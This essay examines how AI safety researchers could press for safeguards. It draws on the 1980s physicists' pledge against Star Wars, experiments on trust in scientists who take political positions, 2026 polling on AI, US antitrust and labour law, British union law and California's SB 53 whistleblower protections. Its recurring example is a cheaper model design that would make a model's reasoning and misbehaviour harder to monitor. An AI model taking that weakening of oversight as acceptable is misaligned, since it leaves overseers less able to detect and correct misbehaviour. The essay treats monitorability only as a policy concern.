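President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. In the spring of 1985 the Pentagon began recruiting university scientists and quickly received some 3,000 inquiries. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". The signers argued, in a text reproduced by the American Physical Society, that famous universities would lend legitimacy to a dubious programme just as it sought more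 support in Congress.

By October the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and a third of Harvard's physicists had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). Physics Today reported 3,700 faculty and 2,800 graduate student signers by May 1986, with majorities in 59 physics departments. Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* reported that nearly 60% of the combined faculties of the top 20 departments had signed.

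Industry scientists had more to lose and made a weaker commitment. In *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress*, dated June 1986, scientists who worked or had worked in company and government laboratories objected to the impression that nearly everyone supported SDI, but they did not promise to refuse SDI work.

Most academics gave up little by signing the pledge. James Ionson, chief scientist of the Star Wars programme, said that the vast majority worked in fields the programme did not need and that the pledge would have no impact at all. Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who spoke for the campaign, conceded in the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* that plenty of people were still willing to do the research. But the Pentagon's research chief said that year that he did not want to fund academics who spoke out against the department's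 aims, even for basic research.

Some colleagues disliked the pledge. Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* notes that around 90 scientists joined a pro-SDI committee. Jack Ruina, who himself had deep doubts about the programme, argued in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* that scientists should be very careful about pressing colleagues to refuse research.

The pledge did not stop SDI. Congress repeatedly gave the programme less than Reagan asked for, but its cost and doubts about the technology are enough to explain that. The signers did make it hard for anyone to claim that physicists were united behind the programme.

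The American Physical Society instead set up a panel that included scientists from weapons laboratories and had access to classified research. In 1987 the panel reported that physicists would need at least a decade of intensive research to know whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work as a missile defense. The society's council then advised against any early commitment to deploy the system. The society took a side on a question its members were qualified to answer, and it published the evidence first. Officials could dismiss the pledge as politics more easily than the report.

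### Experiments on trust

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, mainly because of how Donald Trump had handled the pandemic. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how news of the endorsement affected readers. The 4,260 participants, all in the United States, took an online survey in the summer of 2021. Half of them, chosen at random, read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design.

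Trump supporters who read about *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden rated the journal as much less well informed (by 0.85 standard deviations) and more biased (by 0.63) than Trump supporters who read about its design. The survey also offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had read about the design asked for *Nature*'s article, against 22.9% of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement raised Biden supporters' trust in the journal only slightly, and it did not noticeably change anyone's opinion of the two candidates.

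Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally also fell, but by only 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. When Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed the data, the evidence of damage to *Nature* held up well, but the evidence of damage to other scientists was weaker. Zhang measured attitudes only once, straight after people read the message, so the study can't show how long the effect lasts.

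*Nature*'s editors wrote that "silence was not an option", given Trump's record. The Washington Policy Center, a think tank, answered that silence is the best option if an endorsement changes no votes and harms credibility. Zhang's evidence supports the think tank's position, at least for endorsements.

Hicks doubts that a breach of neutrality explains the result, because Biden supporters saw the same breach and did not mind. In a study Hicks co-wrote, people read a fictional scientist's conclusions about a chemical in consumer products. Participants trusted a scientist who prioritized public health more than one who prioritized economic growth, even if they cared more about growth themselves. Hicks concludes that people accept an expert's values when they fit the expert's job. That seems plausible, and it would help AI safety researchers, whose job is to prevent harm.

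Other researchers have studied scientists who campaign for policies. John Kotcher's team (reported in Eos, *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*) showed more than 1,200 people statements by a fictional meteorologist, ranging from plain findings to calls for specific measures. Beall, Myers and colleagues (*Controversy matters*, 2017) gave 2,453 Americans newspaper articles in which a scientist only described a risk or also demanded a law. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (*Out of the labs and into the streets*, 2025) asked 2,856 people about protests that a scientist had joined or only endorsed. Thürmer and colleagues compared activist scientists with non-activist ones in two experiments with over 1,100 people. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (*Politicized Scientists*, 2024) had 1,700 people rate fictional academics whose political posts came from real tweets.

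| Study | What the scientist did | Effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Eos | Called for limits on coal plants' carbon dioxide | Almost none |
| Eos | Called for more nuclear power plants | Slight fall |
| Beall and colleagues | Demanded binding climate legislation | None |
| Beall and colleagues | Demanded compulsory yearly flu jabs | Fell by 0.38 on an 8-point scale |
| Dablander and colleagues | Joined a climate protest | No fall, compared with only endorsing it |
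| Thürmer and colleagues | Attended rallies or broke the law in protest | Small fall |
| Alabrese and colleagues | Posted strongly partisan messages | 11% lower for Democrats, 39% lower for Republicans |

Warnings and policy demands usually do little harm to a scientist's authority, and open partisanship does more. The evidence on protest is less clear. Thürmer and colleagues compared scientists who protested with scientists who stayed out altogether, and found a small loss of authority. Dablander and colleagues made no such comparison, but they found that a scientist's involvement did not win more support for the protesters or their cause, so protest may also achieve little.

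None of the advocacy studies tested advocacy by a professional society. A society might lose more trust by campaigning than an individual would, because it claims to speak for everyone in the field.

### A party and a hazard

An AI researcher who endorses a senator for supporting AI safety also seems to endorse the senator's views on tax and abortion, about which the researcher has no special knowledge. A warning about a model, by contrast, concerns something the researcher has studied. Other experts can dispute the evidence, and voters of both parties would suffer if a correct warning were ignored.

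People seem to treat expert advice and partisan politics differently. *Endorsements vs. information*, an experiment run in October 2020, found that a vaccine endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised Americans' intention to get vaccinated by 5.5 percentage points, with no difference between the parties. Trump's endorsement of the same vaccine lowered it by about 9 points and divided the parties. Zhang also thinks scientists can campaign on policy without necessarily losing credibility, but that endorsing a candidate may be "one step too far".

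Demands for a particular law rest partly on expertise and partly on what people are willing to risk or give up. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* uses the Star Wars pledge to raise this problem. Readers might have taken the signatures as some physicists' political sentiment or as a professional judgment on whether the system would work. Signers who wanted the public to rely on their expertise needed to say which they meant.

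Experts cannot fully control how people hear their warnings. Alabrese and colleagues found that economists lost credibility with some readers just for sharing research on a politically charged subject. If one party adopts an issue and the other rejects it, even a careful warning will sound partisan to some people, as climate scientists have learned.

### AI in 2026

So far, Americans of both parties worry about AI. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues surveyed them in April 2025 for *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (2025), a few months before the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ban on state AI laws. Later figures come from *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Fox News, 2026), *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) and *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast,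 poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% |
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Government should regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public matters more than innovation | 83% | 77% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | The US should coordinate AI rules with other countries | about 60% | about 40% |
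| Navigator Research, October 2026 | AI needs more regulation | 74% | 61% |
| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |

AI researchers who warn about the technology can therefore still reach voters of both parties. About 8 in 10 adults in the October poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A professional society that asked for this would not be siding with either party.

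The agreement may not last. Trump opposes slowing AI development because of competition with China, and 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of the issue. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from September, found that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI, but few people in the October poll thought either party had an advantage. If politicians start to campaign on that difference, researchers who call for a slowdown will sound like Democrats to many Republicans.

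International coordination is already a partisan question. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to back international work on ways to slow AI, and most Republicans in the Fox News poll would rather avoid such work. The signers should not drop the request for that reason, because a slowdown in one country might only help its rivals. But they would do better to explain why they think a national rule would fail than to treat international agreement as good in itself.

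Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that Americans most trust independent experts outside both government and the AI industry to regulate AI. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" work for the industry, so many people may discount what they say even if they don't campaign. Researchers at universities and nonprofits, and those who have left AI companies, are in a better position to be trusted, as long as they don't depend on the companies for money.

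Employees with several causes could make a separate statement about each. A Republican engineer at Google DeepMind might sign a warning about monitorability but refuse one that also condemned the company's Pentagon contracts.

In the test case, the safety staff could ask a professional society to examine how much harder a model's reasoning would be to read under the cheaper design, and to recommend that nobody use the design without a replacement safeguard. The American Physical Society did much the same for missile defence. Most of the experiments suggest that a society that did this would lose little public trust. But the physicists' panel could study classified research because the Pentagon cooperated. An AI panel would need to see the design, either from the company or from staff who were legally free to share it.

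## What the law lets companies, societies and employees agree

The law limits what safety staff may tell outsiders about a design and what companies, professional societies and unions may agree to do about it. Competition law sets the strictest limits, because it treats most promises between rivals to do less as an offence against their customers.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

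Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, so no justification can make them lawful. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

An agreement among competitors to limit output is normally illegal per se. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement, and that a good motive would probably not help. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised the lawyers' fees, even though they argued that better pay would give the defendants a better defence.

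Dario Amodei conceded in his September essay that some forms of coordination would need the government's support. Within a week, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the subscribers claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) points out that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver.

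The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and several executives endorsing the same essay on the same day is weak evidence of one. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate its case from the others (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that ruling did not decide whether the companies had agreed to anything. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so even a doubtful claim gives company lawyers a reason to advise against joint promises.

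AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and some senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). The worry is that the leading companies would use the rules to keep newcomers out.

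In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about an exemption from antitrust law. Most opposed one but would welcome guidance from the agencies. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, a procedure called a business review. A favourable answer gives some reassurance but would not stop subscribers from suing.

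Companies have more room for joint technical work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that the debate over a waiver has made the law look stricter than it is. In 2014 the federal agencies announced that companies were unlikely to break the law by sharing information about cyber threats if the sharing was properly designed. By analogy, AI companies could probably share methods for measuring how readable a model's reasoning is, if each then decided for itself what to build.

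Rivals may also lobby together. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected joint requests for legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition. "Pacing the Frontier" was therefore fairly safe legally in asking for government tools, although the subscribers cite it as an early step in the alleged conspiracy. Informal encouragement from officials gives no such protection. In 1940 the Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme to support prices, even though officials had tacitly approved it.

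### The engineers who banned price competition

The closest precedent for an AI safety agreement came from the NSPE, the society for licensed engineers. Its code forbade members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. Other societies had punished members for breaking similar rules. In 1954, Hoke recounts, the civil engineers' society expelled or suspended about 14 members for bidding on price for a South Carolina highway contract.

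The Justice Department sued the NSPE, which defended the ban on safety grounds. It argued that if engineers competed on price, some would bid too low and then cut corners, endangering the public. The trial judge did not investigate whether this was true because he thought it made no legal difference.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that competition would endanger public safety. Justice John Paul Stevens called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (p. 695). Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a court could not excuse a restraint on the ground that competition was dangerous, even though engineers' work often affects public safety.

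The Court still accepted that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition (p. 696), and it left the society free to seek permission for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids (pp. 698–699). Quinn (1980), in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, explained that engineers did not have to bid on price, but the society could not forbid its members to do so.

Managers who want a joint slowdown would make nearly the same argument as the engineers, that competition makes companies neglect safety. One of the Chamber's experts thinks the 1978 ruling arguably bars regulators from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Under the rule of reason, the companies could still argue that their agreement improved competition, for example by letting customers compare products they could not otherwise judge, but they could not win by showing that it made a catastrophe less likely.

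### What a professional society could still require

O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, looks for a way round this. The paper argues that a court might apply the rule of reason to a professional society's ban on building unsafe AI, on three conditions:

- A professional body adopts the ban.
- The ban does not directly set prices or output.
- The ban corrects a failure in the market, such as customers' inability to judge what they are buying.

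The third condition comes from a 1999 case in which the Supreme Court refused to condemn a dentists' advertising code without a full analysis. The Court reasoned that patients struggle to check a dentist's claims about price and quality.

O'Keefe admits that the benefit has to go to the customers, so a society could not defend the rule by citing the danger to everyone else, even though that danger is the main reason for it. The society would have to argue that buyers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

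The paper's best analogy is the American Medical Association's former rule against doctors associating professionally with practitioners who rejected scientific medicine. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that this ban should be judged under the rule of reason, but the association eventually lost the case because it had used the ban to organise a boycott of chiropractors. O'Keefe claims that the argument is respectable, but not that it would win.

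The paper also assumes that engineers have no financial interest in the ban. That is doubtful now that many AI researchers hold shares in their employers, because those companies might gain if they all spent less on the race.

The Supreme Court has also treated safety standards more favorably when they rest on expert judgment and come from a process that interested companies cannot control. It explained this in a case where makers of steel conduit had packed a meeting to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code.

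The NSPE's ethics board already gives opinions that limit what engineers may make. In one, it advised that a computer engineer could not write a program that would understate the pollution from power generators. O'Keefe knew of no antitrust challenge to an engineering code apart from the 1978 case.

In the test case, the legally safest rule for a society would forbid members to approve a less readable design unless an independent reviewer had accepted a replacement safeguard. Such a rule sets a standard of quality and leaves companies free to compete in meeting it. A rule against training any model above a given capability would look much more like a limit on output.

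### Unions and the Allen Bradley case

The law lets employees act together in ways that companies may not. Federal courts once used the Sherman Act against strikes, and Congress responded with the Clayton Act of 1914. Under Section 6, human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce". Section 20 lists actions that courts may not forbid in a labour dispute, including stopping work together and persuading others to do so. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 widened the definition of a labour dispute.

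In 1941 the Supreme Court read these laws together and held that a union is exempt as long as it "acts in its self-interest and does not combine with non-labor groups". Two years later it upheld the dismissal of a government case accusing the musicians' union of trying to drive recorded music off the market to protect live performers. That ruling is encouraging for AI staff who object to a technology that could replace them.

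The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allen Bradley Co. v. Local Union No. 3* (1945) marks where the exemption ends. To get more work for its members, an electrical workers' union in New York City used strikes and boycotts to make local contractors agree to buy equipment only from local manufacturers that employed union members. These separate agreements grew into an industry-wide arrangement, with joint agencies that punished contractors who bought elsewhere. Wages rose and hours fell, but the price of electrical equipment soared, and some manufacturers sold identical goods far more cheaply outside New York.

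Manufacturers from outside the city sued and won. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the union's actions would have been lawful if it had acted alone. The union lost the exemption because it had helped businesses control a market, and Congress never meant unions to give employers that power. The Court was willing to assume that one employer's agreement with the union not to buy certain goods would have been legal by itself.

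Justice Owen Roberts thought this distinction unrealistic. If a union signed the same terms with every employer separately, the market would be just as closed, and each employer would know what the others were doing. He also pointed out that a court might infer a conspiracy from employers' similar behaviour, so separate contracts would offer them little protection.

In 1965 the Court added that a union loses its exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose terms on another. The union may still decide on its own to seek the same terms from every employer.

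### Testing the matching pledges

Scott Alexander's matching pledges, in which staff at rival companies promise to strike if their own employer builds a dangerous design, can fall on either side of this line, depending on who is involved.

| Version of the pledge | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Staff at two companies promise each other to strike over their own jobs or conditions | Probably exempt |
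| They make the same promise purely to protect the public | Doubtful |
| Each company then signs a separate contract with its own staff | Probably exempt, unless the companies coordinated |
| Executives arrange the pledges so that both companies can slow down | Exemption lost |

The second row is doubtful because the exemption protects workers who act in their own interest on matters of employment. Staff could argue that a catastrophe would hurt them too, but it would also hurt customers and neighbours. They would have a stronger case if they objected to the automation of their own jobs, as the musicians did.

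A pledge is most likely to be illegal if executives welcome it as a way round competition law. In a footnote on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts that the legal position might change if the pledge looked like "a nod-and-wink deal between Sam and Dario". Both men have publicly called for a slower pace, so a court would have some reason to suspect such a deal. The pledge is safer if managers oppose it and staff do not discuss its terms with them before making it.

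He expects any penalties to be weak. That may be too optimistic, since private plaintiffs have already sued over a few public statements and can claim triple damages.

### When American employees may stop work

Job protection comes from the National Labor Relations Act, not from the exemption from competition law. Section 7 of the Act covers concerted activity for "mutual aid or protection", and section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to punish employees for it.

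Suppose three members of a model-testing team have been working through the night. They ask for more staff and at least two weeks to test each model, and walk out when their manager refuses. Section 7 protects them. In 1962 the Supreme Court protected seven non-union machinists who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop, and hours and staffing are just as clearly working conditions. The company may hire permanent replacements, but it may not fire the strikers, and it must offer them suitable jobs as these become vacant.

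Now suppose the same three walk out to stop the company from adopting the cheaper design, because it would make a model's misbehaviour harder to detect. Their demand concerns the product and the public, so the company could probably fire them lawfully. In 2004 the federal labour board refused to protect nursing home staff who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline, because they had acted for the residents rather than themselves.

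Employees have some legal protection when they take up issues beyond their own workplace. In 1978 the Supreme Court protected workers who handed out a leaflet on the minimum wage and a state law about unions, but it warned that some causes are too weakly connected to employment to be protected. Alexander doubts that staff could cite human extinction as a working condition, because they would have to show harm to their jobs beyond the harm to everything else.

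Staff can sometimes express a safety concern as an employment demand. For example, they could ask the company not to discipline anyone who refuses to certify a model they cannot monitor. Because this demand is about discipline, it has a much better claim to legal protection, and it would still make the cheaper design harder to approve.

Employees' legal protection also depends on how they protest. The labour board generally does not protect employees who refuse part of their work while drawing full pay. Researchers who boycotted only the cheaper design would therefore have a weaker legal position than if they had walked out completely. Employees can also lose protection by criticising their employer publicly. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had attacked the quality of their station's programmes in a leaflet that did not mention their pay dispute.

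A recognised union in the United States faces a similar limit, because the employer must bargain over wages, hours and conditions of employment but may decline to bargain over most decisions about what it makes.

### Supervisors and managers

The Act does not protect supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgment over at least one of twelve personnel matters, such as hiring or firing. Courts also exclude managers who make or carry out the employer's policies.

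The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Yeshiva University* (1980) applied the second exclusion to professionals. The lecturers at Yeshiva, a private university, had voted for a union, and the university refused to bargain with it. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the lecturers were managers because they decided what the university taught, whom it admitted and how it graded them. The labour board had argued that the lecturers exercised independent professional judgment, but the majority thought their professional interests and the university's were essentially the same.

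Stepback and Valle (2024), in *Engineering Ethics and Unionization*, note that the NSPE filed a brief on the university's side, in keeping with its long opposition to unions. They overstate the ruling when they write that it barred lecturers at every private American university from unionising. The Court expressly allowed for institutions where lecturers have less control (n. 31).

It also made clear that most professionals keep their rights. Engineers who lead project teams usually count as employees even when they plan the work and evaluate their colleagues (n. 30). By that standard, most AI researchers would be protected, but a chief scientist, or a team leader who hires and disciplines people, would not. This weakens staff organisations, because the most influential researchers often have those powers.

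Safety staff are a harder case. The Court held that someone can be a manager without making the final decision, if managers effectively follow their recommendations (n. 17). Safety reviewers would therefore have a good claim to protection if the company usually overruled them, but might have none if it always followed their advice. Members of a staff committee that won a real veto over designs might likewise lose their rights.

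### Recognition in Britain

Union recognition in Britain is usually voluntary. If an employer refuses a union's request for recognition, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee under Schedule A1 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992. The union must show that at least 10% of the workers in the group it wants to represent are members. The committee can then order a ballot.

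The Employment Rights Act 2025 made the ballot easier to win. Until then, a union needed a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40% of the whole group. For the 1,200 DeepMind staff in London, that 40% would have been 480 votes. If 400 voted for the union and 250 against, it would have lost under the old rule but would win now. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) reports that separate rules on union access to workplaces took effect on 30 October. Those rules give a union the chance to recruit, but not the right to bargain.

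Steinhorn reported Google DeepMind's argument that bargaining covers only hours and holiday pay. This is right about what the law can compel. Under paragraph 3 of Schedule A1, compulsory bargaining covers "pay, hours and holidays", and the employer has to negotiate but doesn't have to agree. But the same paragraph lets the two sides agree to bargain over more, so Google could discuss military work if it chose.

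British staff have more freedom to choose what to strike over. Section 244 of the 1992 Act protects strikes over disputes that relate "wholly or mainly" to listed subjects, including terms of employment and the allocation of work. The union has to win a ballot and give ten days' notice.

In a 1977 case, a broadcasting union had threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it could have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing members from such broadcasts. DeepMind's unions have asked for something similar, a right to refuse work on moral grounds. They could not rely on Denning's suggestion with confidence, because a judge in the House of Lords later doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into an employment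 one simply by demanding a clause. Parliament has also narrowed the definition of a trade dispute since then.

### Who may blow the whistle

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, added section 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code. The section forbids frontier developers to punish employees for reporting safety problems or to use contracts to silence them, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no such responsibility has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality but not reports of dangers that break no law.

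An employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

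Journalists and outside evaluators are not on that list, so SB 53 would not protect staff for sharing a design with METR. The researchers OpenAI fired in October could not have relied on the act for most of their contacts with outside safety groups.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect staff who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. The bill had apparently not passed by late November 2026, when Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, described a federal approach that still relied mostly on voluntary safeguards. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*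 (2026), Crowell & Moring expects both parties to be interested in AI safety bills but cannot predict their timing under a divided government.

Anthropic has proposed a federal bill that would also require companies to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, so staff in California could gain or lose depending on the final wording.

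Britain's law is wider than California's. It covers workers in any job who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered and that speaking out is in the public interest. They can report to their employer or a regulator, and in some circumstances to the press.

Legal protection also works only for people who use the approved channels, and companies are good at identifying those who do not. Alexander notes that some companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, assuming that a worried person rereads it. Someone who complained internally before the leak is an obvious suspect. He recommends talking to a lawyer first and mentions Psst, a nonprofit that advises technology workers.

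In the test case, the safety staff would probably qualify as covered employees under SB 53. They would struggle to show a specific and substantial danger, because the cheaper design would only make some later failure harder to notice. They would have a much stronger case if the company had promised in its published safety framework to keep its models' reasoning readable. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so breaking that promise would be a violation that staff could report to the attorney general. The company could avoid the violation by amending the framework first, but it would then have to publish and explain the change.
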